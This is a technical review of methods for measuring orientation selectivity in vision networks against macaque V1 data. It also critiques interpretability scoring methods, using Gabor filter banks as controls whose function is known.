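For *Orientation Selectivity in Macaque V1*, Ringach, Shapley and Hawken (2002) recorded 308 neurons in anaesthetised macaques. They found the spatial frequency, speed and window size that drove each cell best. They then showed drifting gratings in orientation steps of 15° or 20° and averaged the spike rate over four seconds. *Comparison of orientation encoding across layers within single columns of primate V1* instead reports the responses of 661 neurons to one fixed set of gratings, with 36 directions and four spatial frequencies, and analyses each cell at its best frequency.

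The version for a network has four steps:

1. Decide how many degrees the image spans, so that the gratings' frequencies correspond to those in the V1 studies.
2. Show each grating at several phases, because a still image cannot drift. With four phases a quarter-cycle apart, the root mean square of a linear filter's responses is the same wherever the stripes start.
3. Find the spatial frequency at which the unit responds most.
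4. Plot the response at that frequency against orientation, which gives the tuning curve.

The same code should measure the tuning of the Gabor filters and the learned units. One presentation of each grating is enough unless the model adds noise, as the VOneBlock does.

The third step affects the result. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026), which examines models of mouse V1, averages over all spatial frequencies instead of choosing the best one. A Gabor filter is more sharply tuned to orientation for gratings above its preferred spatial frequency and less sharply tuned for gratings below it, so the two methods can give different tuning curves for the same filter.

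### The selectivity index and the half-width

The orientation selectivity index uses the whole tuning curve. If r_k is the response to a grating at angle θ_k, then

OSI = |Σ_k r_k exp(2iθ_k)| / Σ_k r_k

Each response is treated as a vector of length r_k whose angle is twice the grating's orientation, because a grating turned by 180° looks the same. The orientation selectivity index (OSI) is the length of the vectors' sum divided by the sum of their lengths. It is 0 if the unit responds equally to every orientation and 1 if it responds to only one. Physiologists often report the circular variance, which is 1 − OSI.

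Some papers use the same name for a simpler measure, the difference between the responses at the preferred orientation and at right angles to it, divided by their sum. Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser (2014), in *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, tested a similar measure that divides the difference by the preferred response alone. When they simulated ten noisy trials from a cell with no orientation tuning, this measure was 0.58, because the orientation with the largest response by chance counts as the preferred one. They recommend circular variance, which noise affects much less.

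The half-width measures how far a grating has to turn from the preferred orientation before the response falls by half. Researchers usually get it by fitting a smooth curve, such as the von Mises function:

r(θ) = b + A exp{κ[cos 2(θ − θ₀) − 1]}

Here θ₀ is the preferred orientation, b is the baseline, A is the height of the peak above it, and the concentration κ sets how narrow the peak is. The half-width at half height above the baseline is

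½ arccos(1 − ln 2 / κ)

For a curve with κ = 2 and no baseline, 1 − ln 2 / 2 is 0.653. Its arccosine is 49.2°, and the half-width is half of that, about 25°.

For closely spaced orientations, the index of this curve is I₁(2)/I₀(2) = 1.591/2.280, or 0.70, where I₀ and I₁ are modified Bessel functions. Many analyses first subtract the curve's minimum so that no response is negative. The minimum is e⁻², or 0.135, in the same units, so the index becomes 1.591/(2.280 − 0.135), or about 0.74.

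The subtraction matters far more if the unit responds at every orientation. The second column below adds a baseline equal to half the peak's height above that baseline.

| Measure | No baseline | Baseline of 0.5A |
|---|---|---|
| Half-width at half height above the baseline | 25° | 25° |
| Half-width at 71% of the maximum response | 17° | 22° |
| Index after subtracting the minimum | 0.74 | 0.74 |
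| Index without subtraction | 0.70 | 0.27 |

After subtraction the two curves look identical, even though one unit barely responds to gratings at right angles to its preferred orientation and the other responds to them at a third of its maximum.

Ringach and colleagues measured the half-width at 71% of the maximum, without subtracting anything. Their median half-width was 23.5°, and their median circular variance was 0.61, which corresponds to an index of 0.39. The circular variances were spread almost evenly over the whole range, and in every layer of V1 at least a quarter of the cells had values above 0.65.

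A Gabor filter can match one of these medians but not the other. With a circular envelope and σf = 1/3, its half-width at 71% is 23°, almost exactly the V1 median. Its circular variance is only 0.39, below the V1 median, because its response falls nearly to zero at right angles to the preferred orientation, while many V1 cells still respond there. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* reports that filters learned by sparse coding, which describes each image with as few active filters as possible, also cluster at low circular variances.

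A comparison with published V1 values therefore has to use the same definitions. *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway* does this by applying Ringach and colleagues' two measures, including their smoothing step, to a model's units. A fitted curve is still useful for measuring the half-width. *Cortical recurrence supports resilience to sensory variance in the primary visual cortex* fits a von Mises curve to each neuron's responses but computes circular variance from the unfitted responses, so this global measure does not depend on how well the curve fits.

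### A permutation test

The index is above zero for almost any uneven curve, so a researcher needs to know how large it would be by chance. For recordings, Mazurek and colleagues recommend testing whether the summed arrows from repeated trials point consistently in one direction. A network without noise gives identical trials, so this test does not apply. A permutation test shuffles the orientations instead:

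1. Compute the unit's index at each spatial frequency and keep the largest.
2. Shuffle the orientation labels on each frequency's curve, recompute the indices and again keep the largest.
3. Repeat this B times. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled values at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1).

Both steps must keep the largest value, because otherwise the real curve would have several chances at a high index and each shuffled curve would have only one.

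For the worked example's curve, sampled at 36 orientations and with its minimum subtracted, about 5% of shuffles should give an index above 0.33. If the unit had five equally shaped curves, one per frequency, this threshold would rise to about 0.41. The unshuffled curve's index is 0.74, well above both thresholds.

A pass shows that the response changes with orientation in an orderly way, but the change may be tiny. If a unit's response follows a cosine between 100 and 101, its index is 0.5 after subtraction, which also passes, but about 0.0025 without it. A table of "selective" units should therefore include the size of the modulation relative to the average response and allow for the roughly 5% of untuned units that pass by chance at the usual threshold.

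### Twenty-two properties of single neurons

Only some of the 22 properties in Brain-Score's V1 property score concern orientation tuning. Others include surround suppression and the response to textures. In 2021, the score's designers used it to compare networks with macaque V1. They treated several layers from each of 13 networks as a possible V1 and assumed four different fields of view for each network, which gave 736 candidates. From each candidate, they sampled as many units as the original study had sampled neurons.

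For each property, the score depends on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, rescaled so that its maximum is 1:

S = (1 − D_model) / (1 − D_V1)

D_model is the distance between the model's distribution and the published one. D_V1 is the distance expected between two experiments on V1, so a model scores 1 if it differs from the data no more than a repeat experiment would. The final score is the average across seven groups of properties.

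A Gabor bank with parameters sampled from V1 measurements, followed by divisive normalisation, scored 0.90, while the best network layer scored 0.81. A bank with Cadena and colleagues' settings scored 0.70, below many of the networks. For almost every property, at least one network layer scored above 0.95, but no single layer matched them all. Layers that matched V1's receptive-field sizes tended to match its responses to texture less well, which suggests that V1-like properties are spread over several stages of these networks.

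The property score also correlated at 0.61 with how well the candidates predicted V1 responses through regression, so the two methods partly agree. However, an adversarially trained network predicted V1 slightly better than the Gabor bank did. The newest network designs tested were from 2019, and none were vision transformers, so the ranking is now mainly of historical interest.

### Orientation tuning in vision transformers

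Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, applied the method to vision transformers. These networks can combine distant patches of an image from the first layer, so their design does not restrict a unit to a small part of the image.

Mohan and colleagues used gratings with 36 orientations, four phases and five spatial frequencies, each under a Gaussian envelope. Their main units were features from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. The aim is for each feature to have a single meaning. They trained a separate dictionary of 2,048 features for each layer they tested, using 256 randomly rotated photographs. They then averaged each feature's response over all patches, subtracted the minimum of its tuning curve and applied the permutation test described above.

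The half-widths of the selective features stayed mostly between 15° and 40°, which Mohan and colleagues call V1-like. That range is easy to reach, since a Gabor filter with a circular envelope falls inside it for any σf from about 0.27 to 0.72, and even a pure cosine, the broadest simple form of tuning, has a half-width of 45°. Ringach and colleagues measured half-width at 71% of the maximum rather than at half height. For a von Mises curve with no baseline, their V1 median of 23.5° corresponds to about 34° at half height, towards the upper end of the range.

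Two other choices tend to raise measured selectivity. For each feature, Mohan and colleagues chose the spatial frequency with the highest index, whereas a physiologist would choose the one with the strongest response. A feature could therefore count as selective because of a frequency at which it hardly responds. They also subtracted the minimum response, which removes the part of the response common to all orientations.

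The gratings were also coarse. For patches 14 or 16 pixels wide, the formula in *IRIS* gives a finest grating of 5 or 6 cycles per image. If the image spans 8°, as the VOneBlock assumes, that is about 0.7 cycles per degree. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) describes a V1-like bank with preferred frequencies from 0.5 to 11.3 cycles per degree. The *IRIS* test would include no grating at the preferred frequency of most filters in such a bank.

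The depth profiles come from a separate measure that uses the whole layer. It correlates the layer's table of dissimilarities between gratings with a table based only on their difference in orientation. In most networks the correlation rose in the early layers and fell later, but the training method changed the profile:

- In the DINO networks, which learn without labels by matching the outputs of another copy of the network, it stayed high until about 60% of the way through.
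- In AIMv2, which learns to predict parts of its input in sequence, it had collapsed by 10%.
- In MAE, which learns to fill in hidden patches, it was still rising at the last layer.

Within each family except AIMv2, networks of different sizes had almost the same profile at matched relative depths. Mohan and colleagues compare the rise and fall across layers with the visual pathway, where orientation selectivity is weak in the retina, peaks in V1 and declines in later areas.

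Later layers still encode orientation despite the decline. A ridge regression could recover it from every layer tested, with an R² above 0.95, so other features have probably become more important in those layers' dissimilarities. The evidence that training method causes the differences is limited, because Mohan and colleagues tested only one or two families for most methods, and the families differ in other ways, such as their training images.

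### The control that IRIS lacks

Mohan and colleagues did not run a fixed filter bank, but they did compare one network, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, with its untrained version. Training increased the number of selective units in the early and middle layers and reduced selectivity in the deep ones. That comparison used the network's own neurons, not the sparse-autoencoder features used to measure the half-widths. Sparse coding of natural images can produce oriented filters, so some of those features' selectivity could come from the autoencoder's dictionary rather than the transformer.

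A Gabor bank would test whether the analysis itself produces V1-like tuning widths. The filters' orientation half-widths are known in advance to be 33° for σf = 1/3 and 22° for σf = 1/2, using the root mean square over phases. If the analysis recovered those values from the filters, the grating code and curve fitting would be sound for filters of that kind. The researcher could then train a sparse autoencoder on the bank's outputs and measure its features in the same way. If filters with half-widths of 10° or 60° also produced features between 15° and 40°, the autoencoder would be creating the V1-like range.

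The bank's score would also provide a reference for judging the scores at each layer. Even a system built from oriented filters will not reach a correlation of 1, because the gratings differ in frequency and phase as well as orientation. The bank has only one stage, so it cannot serve as a control for the rise and fall in scores across layers. HMAX could, because it has several stages and is not trained end to end.

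### A network that predicts V1 but understates its effects

The transformers in *IRIS* never received V1 data. Prokop et al. (2026) instead repeated a broad set of classical experiments on a leading network trained to predict macaque V1 responses to natural images. They report this work in *State-of-the-Art DNN Models of Primary Visual Cortex Only Partially Predict Results*, an abstract for the FENS Forum, a European neuroscience conference.

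The network reproduced the direction of several effects. Its responses fell when a pattern extended into the surround, and the size of the drop depended on contrast and orientation. Its responses were also stronger to black than to white, and it responded weakly to second-order patterns, which differ in texture or contrast but not in average brightness. But the effects, and the variability of the responses, were often several times smaller than in real neurons. The network made accurate predictions for natural images without learning these properties at full strength, perhaps because such images rarely isolate them.

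The abstract gives no figures for individual experiments and does not mention a fixed model. The co-authors had to adapt the classical stimuli to the network's visual field, resolution and training images, which could have weakened some effects. Testing a Gabor bank with divisive normalisation on both the original and adapted stimuli would help to show whether the weak surround suppression comes from the stimuli or the network. If the bank's suppression was also much weaker with the adapted stimuli, the stimuli would be partly responsible. If the bank showed the expected suppression with both sets, the weak effect would more likely come from the network.

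### From V1-like tuning to brain-like

Finding V1-like tuning in a network is evidence of resemblance to the brain only if less brain-like systems would usually lack such tuning. Orientation tuning is therefore weak evidence, since a single Gabor filter has it.

The 2021 comparison directly tested whether V1-like orientation tuning is a sign that the whole network is brain-like, by measuring whether networks made the same errors as people when naming objects in images. Agreement with people correlated at 0.79 with the overall V1 property score, but negatively with the match to V1's orientation tuning. The 52 data points are not independent, because they came from 13 networks with four fields of view each, but they don't support the inference from orientation tuning to the whole network.

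The test is also partly circular for a fixed bank. The designers sampled the winning bank's orientations, frequencies, envelope shapes and surround suppression from the V1 literature. The benchmark's target distributions come from the same literature, in some cases the same papers, so the bank passes part of the test by construction.

| Property | How the bank gets it | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
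| Preferred orientation | Sampled from V1 measurements | The measuring code works |
| Preferred spatial frequency | Sampled from V1 measurements | The code works and the scale in degrees is right |
| Orientation half-width | Follows largely from sampled envelope shapes | Gabor functions describe the peak of the curve well |
| Circular variance | Follows from the shapes, output function and normalisation | Partly a real test, since a Gabor filter has no baseline response |
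| Surround suppression | Strength based on V1 data, then adjusted | Mostly that the normalisation stage works as intended |
| Stronger response to natural textures than to matched noise | Not set from V1 data | Evidence about the model |

Matches in the first two rows make the bank a useful positive control, but they give almost no new information about how V1 works.

Choosing the best of many versions can also build in a match to V1, even when no measurement is copied. The designers tried 80 versions of the bank and reported the best. There were 736 candidate networks, so the number of attempts does not explain the bank's lead. The designers also rescaled every model's outputs so that its median baseline and median maximum response equalled those of V1. This partly builds in the scores for response size, for the networks as well as the bank.

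A result is more informative when the relevant V1 data weren't used to build the model. Piper and colleagues set their front end's constants from neurons in the LGN, the relay before V1, so the improvement it brought in surround modulation was not built in. The VOneBlock's match on preferred orientation was almost guaranteed, because the model was built using V1 measurements of that property.

A researcher can list the source of each property before running the test, then report separate averages for built-in properties and the rest. Adding a second Gabor bank, with parameters spread evenly over the same ranges, shows how much of the first bank's score comes from having parameters drawn from V1 distributions. Comparisons between the network and the first bank should rely mainly on properties that neither model received from V1 data or selection.

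## Testing interpretability scores on filters whose function is known

A learned unit may get a low interpretability score because it has no simple function, or because the method missed one. A Gabor filter's function is known, since its formula gives its response to every image, so if it scores low, the cause is the scoring method, the images or the judge.

### Matching units to labelled concepts

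The oldest of the main methods compares units with a picture dictionary. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a dataset called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts. Most are objects, parts of objects and scenes, but there are also 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. The method scores a unit in five steps:

1. Run all the Broden images through the network and record the unit's response at every position.
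2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge each response map to the size of its labels and mark the places above the threshold.
4. For each concept, divide the area that both the marks and the label cover by the area that at least one of them covers.
5. Give the unit the concept with the highest ratio, as long as the ratio is above 0.04.

A layer's score is the number of different concepts that its units match.

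A Gabor filter would probably score badly, because an oriented edge of a certain width is unlikely to have its own label. Suppose the closest label is "striped". Texture labels cover whole images and ignore stripe direction. If a quarter of the striped images have roughly vertical stripes, and a quarter of those have the right spacing, a vertical filter that marked exactly those images would get a ratio of 1/16, or 0.06. A real filter would also respond to other textures and miss parts of the striped images, so it could easily fall below 0.04. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit cannot score well if its concept is missing from Broden.

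People also checked the automatic labels for an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Some raters first identified the units with a valid human description. Other raters then judged whether the human descriptions and the automatic labels for those units fitted the image patches that excited each unit most.

| | First convolutional layer | Fifth convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Units with a valid human description | 57 of 96 (59%) | 194 of 256 (76%) |
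| Human descriptions that raters accepted | 82% | 91% |
| Automatic labels that raters accepted | 37% | 71% |

Acceptance falls by 34 percentage points from the fifth layer to the first for the automatic labels, but by only 9 for the human descriptions. Most of the method's difficulty with early units therefore comes from its vocabulary, though people have some difficulty too. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) note in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the same method, that texture detectors are particularly hard to label. They class 36 of the 57 first-layer units as colour units, 19 as texture units and 2 as object units. A first-layer filter covers only a few pixels, so an object name can describe it only partially at best.

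In one case the method labelled a fourth-layer unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". We can't easily tell which label is right for a learned unit, but "crosswalk" would be wrong for a horizontal Gabor filter, because we know what the filter responds to.

Bau and colleagues also ran a negative control in which they randomly rotated AlexNet's fifth layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of all 256 old ones. The rotated layer carries the same information, but its units matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. The same control would work on a Gabor bank. If the bank and its rotated copy both scored near zero, the scores would not distinguish an edge detector from a meaningless mixture.

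### Choosing the image that excites a unit

In other methods, people predict a unit's behaviour. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed participants nine images that strongly excite a unit and nine that excite it least. The participants then chose which of two new photographs excites it more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The study covered nine networks, with 84 randomly chosen units from each and 30 participants per unit. When the reference images were photographs, participants were right about 80% of the time across the networks. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was then almost ten years old.

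Those scores come from the easiest version of the task, in which one of the two new photographs was among those in ImageNet that excited the unit most and the other was among those that excited it least. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task for two networks with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of each unit's responses. Accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic reference images it fell almost to chance. The units that were easiest in the first version did not reliably stay easy. A high score therefore shows that people can recognise the images that excite a unit most, not that they can predict its response to an ordinary photograph.

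Zimmermann and colleagues left out the networks' first convolutional layers because anyone can interpret those filters by looking at their weights. This was reasonable for their purpose, but it removed the units whose function is easiest to verify.

A Gabor filter could get a high score on this task even if participants never notice which orientation it prefers. The photographs that least excite a vertical filter's energy response are plain ones, such as an empty sky, so a participant could do well by always picking the busier photograph. A test of whether people have understood the orientation needs two photographs with the same overall contrast, only one of which is dominated by vertical edges.

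Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a related problem with learned units. They replaced the strongly exciting reference images with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what the unit prefers. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer ViT-B/32, apparently because they could rule out one photograph that resembled the least exciting images. In the original study, the scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting the new scores from these leaves about 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses their order.

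### An automated index

Human experiments are expensive, so Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, replaced the participants with a formula. They take the five images that excite a unit most and compute their average similarity to one another. The idea is that a unit with a clear function has favourite images that look alike. They measure similarity in three ways:

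- by the images' average colour;
- by LPIPS, which compares the activity that the two images produce in a trained network such as AlexNet;
- by whether the images have the same category label.

To check LPIPS against people, Klindt and colleagues ran it on the trials that Zimmermann and colleagues had given to participants. In each trial, LPIPS was used to pick the photograph most similar to any of the nine images that activated the unit most strongly. Its agreement with people reached 0.71 in the early layers of ResNet-50, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and was lower in later layers. Klindt and colleagues call this a good first proxy for human judgement, but it leaves a lot of room for error on any single unit.

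They also applied their approach to biological recordings, so it is relevant to comparing networks with brains. They used the NSD fMRI data and two sets of recordings from the later part of the macaque visual pathway, one with 449 recording sites and the other with 159 neurons. In each dataset, a clustering algorithm found combinations of neurons or voxels that were more interpretable than single neurons or voxels. In the fMRI data, this advantage tended to be larger for colour in early visual areas and for category labels in areas that respond most to faces and bodies.

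Noise could account for part of this result. It affects which images appear to excite a voxel most, so the top five can look unrelated even if the voxel's function is simple. Combining many voxels averages out some of the noise. A researcher could measure the effect of noise by adding it to a Gabor filter's responses until they are as unreliable as a voxel's. The filter's function would stay the same, so any fall in its index would come from the noise.

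The index also depends heavily on the similarity measure, so the same filter could look interpretable by one measure and uninterpretable by another. The photographs that most strongly activate a vertical filter might show a fence, a radiator and a row of books, which differ in colour and category. LPIPS would probably rate them as more alike than a measure based on colour or category would, because it uses networks whose early filters often resemble Gabor filters.

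### Pointing at a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that do not offer a choice between two images. They tested two vision transformers trained on labelled images (ViT-S and ViT-B) and four that were foundation models, large general-purpose networks that other systems build on. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from each network's final representation, then chose the features that mattered most for classifying 559 ImageNet photographs.

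Participants studied a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly excite the feature, along with heatmaps of where it responds in each. In the localisation task, they clicked on a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. In the description task, they described the feature in a short phrase and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues recruited about 440 people and kept the 377 who passed their quality checks, which left about 13,400 responses.

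The localisation score uses p, the percentage of the heatmap's pixels that are no stronger than the clicked one, written as a fraction. If the heatmap's mean value is at the fraction m, the score is

s = 0.5 p / m, if p is below m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

For a feature concentrated in a small area, m might be 0.8. A click at p = 0.95 then scores 0.875.

The formula puts the mean response at 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. But random clicks score 0.75 − m/2 on average, which is 0.5 when m is 0.5 and only 0.35 when m is 0.8. The score is therefore biased against concentrated features. Simulating random clicks is an easy way to find the true chance level for any set of heatmaps.

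The description task has two scores. Plausibility is the similarity between the phrase and patches from the nine photographs, as measured by CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. Chance is 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different participants' phrases for the same feature.

| Network | Localisation | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3% | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
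| ViT-B, supervised | 86% | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71% | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6% | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7% | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4% | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

Every foundation model scored below ViT-B, the supervised network of the same size, on all three measures of interpretability. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, even though it came last in localisation and agreement, so their confidence was a poor guide to interpretability. Choosing features that matter for naming objects may have helped the supervised networks, because such features are likely to be easy to name.

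Networks with more concentrated features were easier to interpret, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for localisation. The random-click calculation puts such features at a disadvantage, so it cannot explain this result. ImageNet accuracy did not correlate significantly with any of the scores, but a sample of six networks could reveal only a very strong relationship.

A Gabor filter could score poorly on both tasks. It responds along every suitable edge in a photograph, so its heatmap would be spread out, and spread-out heatmaps were associated with lower scores in this study. In the description task, CLIP might rate "fence" as a better match than "vertical edges" for patches that show fences, although only the second phrase describes what the filter detects. A researcher can check this without participants by comparing CLIP's score for the correct phrase with its scores for a list of object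 names.

Researchers could also use the Gabor filter to check the heatmaps, which come from RISE, a method that estimates where a feature responds by covering random parts of the image. They would compare the filter's heatmap with its actual response map.

### What component analysis recovers from a Gabor bank

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) proposed an interpretability method in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* for finding the image properties that account for most of the variation in a layer's activity. To test it, they built a bank of 28 Gabor filters that differed only in spatial frequency, orientation and phase, so the method should find these three properties.

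They recorded the bank's responses to photographs and reduced them to three or six components with four standard techniques. For each component, they generated a series of images that moved from one end of the component to the other, and looked at what changed.

| Technique | Frequency | Orientation | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Found | Missed | Found |
| Independent component analysis | Found | Found | Found |
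| Non-negative matrix factorisation | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Locally linear embedding | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The results were the same with three components and with six. Dey and colleagues suggest that principal component analysis missed orientation because it forces its components to be at right angles to each other, whereas independent component analysis does not. Non-negative matrix factorisation cannot use negative values, and the images along each of its components hardly changed.

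The most useful result of this test is that two of the four techniques detected none of three properties the filters certainly had. If either of these techniques detected no orientation component in a learned layer, that would be very weak evidence that the layer does not encode orientation.

The success of independent component analysis is harder to judge. Dey and colleagues identified the properties by eye, knowing what they were looking for, and warn that this invites confirmation bias. Phase was probably the easiest property to find, because the two ends of a component represent opposite patterns, and the opposite of a light stripe is a dark one. The test also used one small filter bank with a narrow range of frequencies, from 0.2 to 0.3 cycles per pixel. The envelopes had a standard deviation of 2 pixels in patches 7 pixels wide, so the patch edges cut each envelope off at about a third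 of its peak height. The filters' real tuning therefore differs somewhat from the tuning the formula gives.

A researcher could remove most of the subjectivity by showing gratings of known frequency, orientation and phase to the filter bank, then calculating how much of each component's variation each property explains. The calculation needs sine and cosine terms for orientation and phase, because both are periodic.

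Dey and colleagues then applied the method to the first two layers of InceptionV1, an object-recognition network. Independent component analysis found all seven properties they expected from earlier studies of these layers: the three Gabor properties and four kinds of colour contrast. Principal component analysis missed Gabor frequency in the first layer and green–red contrast in both. The Gabor test supports the results for the first layer, where many units are Gabor-like. It is much less informative about deeper layers, where the important properties are unknown and may have no simple names.

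### Rebuilding a model from a description

Mehta and colleagues tested whether a description can be detailed enough to reproduce a whole model. In their rebuild test, fresh sessions of the language model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote programs from a 185-word summary of the original model. These programs scored 0.451, compared with 0.488 for the original.

The rebuilt programs had 292 to 358 lines of code, compared with 742 in the original, and about a third as many numerical constants. Much of the original's detail was therefore unnecessary for a score of 0.451, though some of it presumably accounts for the remaining 0.037.

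Mehta and colleagues repeated the test on the best program at eight points in the search. The rebuilds kept 96% of the original score on average. Between rounds 87 and 600, the originals improved from 0.467 to 0.488 and grew from 373 to 865 lines, while the rebuilds stayed between 0.445 and 0.470. The 200-word descriptions conveyed the later improvements least well.

It is unclear how much of the result comes from the description. The phrase "multi-scale Gabor filters with divisive normalisation" condenses a lot of mathematics and is useful only to a reader who already knows that mathematics. The rebuilding sessions had that knowledge, and they also received the task. A session given the task but no summary might well have written a normalised Gabor bank too, since the search agent arrived at one within nine rounds.

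Some of the evidence does point to the sessions' shared knowledge. With the shared Gabor component removed, the rebuilds' predictions correlated with one another at 0.77 to 0.83, compared with 0.64 to 0.69 with the original. The sessions filled the gaps in the summary in similar ways that differed from the original code.

There is also evidence that the summaries conveyed something specific, though they conveyed the general type of program much better than the differences between versions. On the same measure, an AlexNet layer matched the original less closely than the rebuilds did. Across seven later stages of the search, each original's predictions correlated with those of its own rebuilds at 0.895, compared with 0.753 for all mismatched pairs, which included classical models and AlexNet layers. But among programs from the same search, mismatched pairs reached 0.877, and only three of the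 seven originals agreed most with their own rebuilds.

The most direct control is to rebuild the model without a description. Mehta and colleagues did this for their arithmetic and language tasks. In the language tasks, the rebuilt models' errors correlated with the original's at 0.74 with a description and 0.51 without one. For the vision program, they used AlexNet and the Gabor filters for comparison instead. If sessions without a summary had scored 0.445 in predicting visual cortex, the summary would have contributed only 0.006 of the 0.451 score.

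An unusual bank of Gabor filters could show whether the sessions rebuild filters from the summary or from prior knowledge. Suppose the summary specifies filters at 7°, 31° and 118°, with stripes five times as long as they are wide. Rebuilds with those filters would mean that the sessions used the summary, while rebuilds with eight evenly spaced orientations would mean that they relied on the textbook version.

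A description can be enough to rebuild a model without explaining its units. The first program in the search, a random projection of the pixels, scored 0.148, and both of its rebuilds had exactly the same score. One sentence can specify such a program, but nobody could look at one of its features and predict which photographs would excite it.

### The bias towards nameable objects

The human tests mostly explain units with natural photographs, which make some functions much easier to see than others. If nine photographs all contain a dog, most people will notice within seconds. If the photographs share only strong vertical contrast at one spatial frequency, people may notice fences and tree trunks instead. Yet the Gabor filter's function is simpler than a dog detector's, since a formula with five parameters describes it completely and nobody has such a formula for recognising dogs.

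A low score for a Gabor filter would therefore reveal a bias in the test. The same bias would affect learned units that detect edges and make early layers seem less interpretable than late ones, even if researchers understood the early layers better. The first-layer results of Bau and colleagues fit this explanation, because people could describe many of the units for which the automatic labels failed.

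A high score can also mislead, because a unit can score well when its description is incomplete. Suppose a learned unit responds to dogs, and half as strongly to brown carpets. The nine photographs that activate it most strongly would all show dogs. Participants would call it a dog detector, agree with one another and recognise new photographs of dogs, so the unit would do well in most of these tests. Zimmermann and colleagues found that accuracy fell with less extreme photographs, which suggests that incomplete descriptions like this are common. The description of a Gabor filter is complete, because the formula covers its weak responses as well as its strong ones.

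A good reply to this argument is that these scores are meant to measure usefulness to people. Colin and colleagues mention clinical decision support and autonomous driving, where a user may need to know what a model is responding to. A formula for a unit is of little use to a doctor who cannot tell from example images what the unit detects, so on this view a low score for a Gabor filter is correct.

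The reply is convincing as long as the score is taken to measure how well a particular explanation works for a particular audience. Nine photographs are a poor way to explain a Gabor filter to someone who has never heard of one. A picture of its weights, or a few gratings with the filter's response to each, would probably help the same person a great deal, and an engineer could use the formula. The filter is identical in each case, so the difference in scores would come from the explanation and the audience. The score is therefore not a fixed property of the unit, and a low score from photographs alone does not show that a layer has no understandable function.

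### Testing people on a Gabor bank

Bau and colleagues, Zimmermann and colleagues, and Colin and colleagues all asked people about units from neural networks. None of these studies included a Gabor or normalisation model, so we can only predict how people would score on one. The experiment would take fairly little work because it could reuse the existing tasks.

The test would need four groups of units: Gabor energy filters, the same filters after divisive normalisation, learned units from an early and a late layer, and filters with random weights as a negative control. Half the participants would see the photographs that activate each unit most, and the other half would see gratings labelled with the unit's response. All participants would then judge which of two new photographs activates the unit more. Some pairs would combine a photograph that activates the unit strongly with one that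 activates it weakly, and other pairs would have equal contrast. The researchers would also measure accuracy with uninformative reference images, as Colin and colleagues did, and use it as the chance level for each group.

Thirty responses are too few to judge a single filter, since at 80% accuracy the 95% interval is about 14 percentage points either way. Forty filters in each group would give 1,200 responses per condition, which is enough to compare the groups if the analysis allows for differences between filters and between participants.

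Normalised filters should be easier to understand from photographs than plain energy filters. This follows from the earlier worked example, which used an exponent of 2, a constant of 0.2 and a pool of one vertical and one horizontal filter. For example, one photograph might show a high-contrast lattice and another might show faint vertical blinds.

| Photograph | Vertical contrast | Horizontal contrast | Energy response | Normalised response |
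|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Faint blinds | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

The lattice has as much horizontal contrast as vertical, yet the plain vertical filter responds more strongly to it than to the blinds. The normalised filter responds more strongly to the blinds, so the photographs that activate it most should show the vertical orientation more clearly, and participants should find that orientation easier to identify.

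The possible results for the Gabor filters have different implications for the scores of learned units:

| Result for Gabor filters | Likely explanation | Consequence for learned units |
|---|---|---|
| Low with photographs, high with gratings | Photographs hide the function | A low score from photographs is weak evidence that a unit has no simple function |
| High for extreme pairs, near chance for pairs of equal contrast | People notice contrast and miss orientation | High scores in the easy task may reflect a partial description |
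| Low with both kinds of explanation | People cannot use either explanation in this task | The task is unsuitable for low-level units |
| High in every condition | The task works for simple filters | A low score for an early unit is informative |
| No higher than for random filters | The task does not detect a clear function | Scores for low-level units mean little |

A mixture of the first two results seems most likely. With photographs as the explanation, participants would probably do well on extreme pairs by choosing the busier image and do badly on pairs of equal contrast. With gratings, they should do well on both. Late learned units would probably score higher than the Gabor filters with photographs. That ranking would show that people name objects more readily than edges, even though only the Gabor filters have a fully known function.
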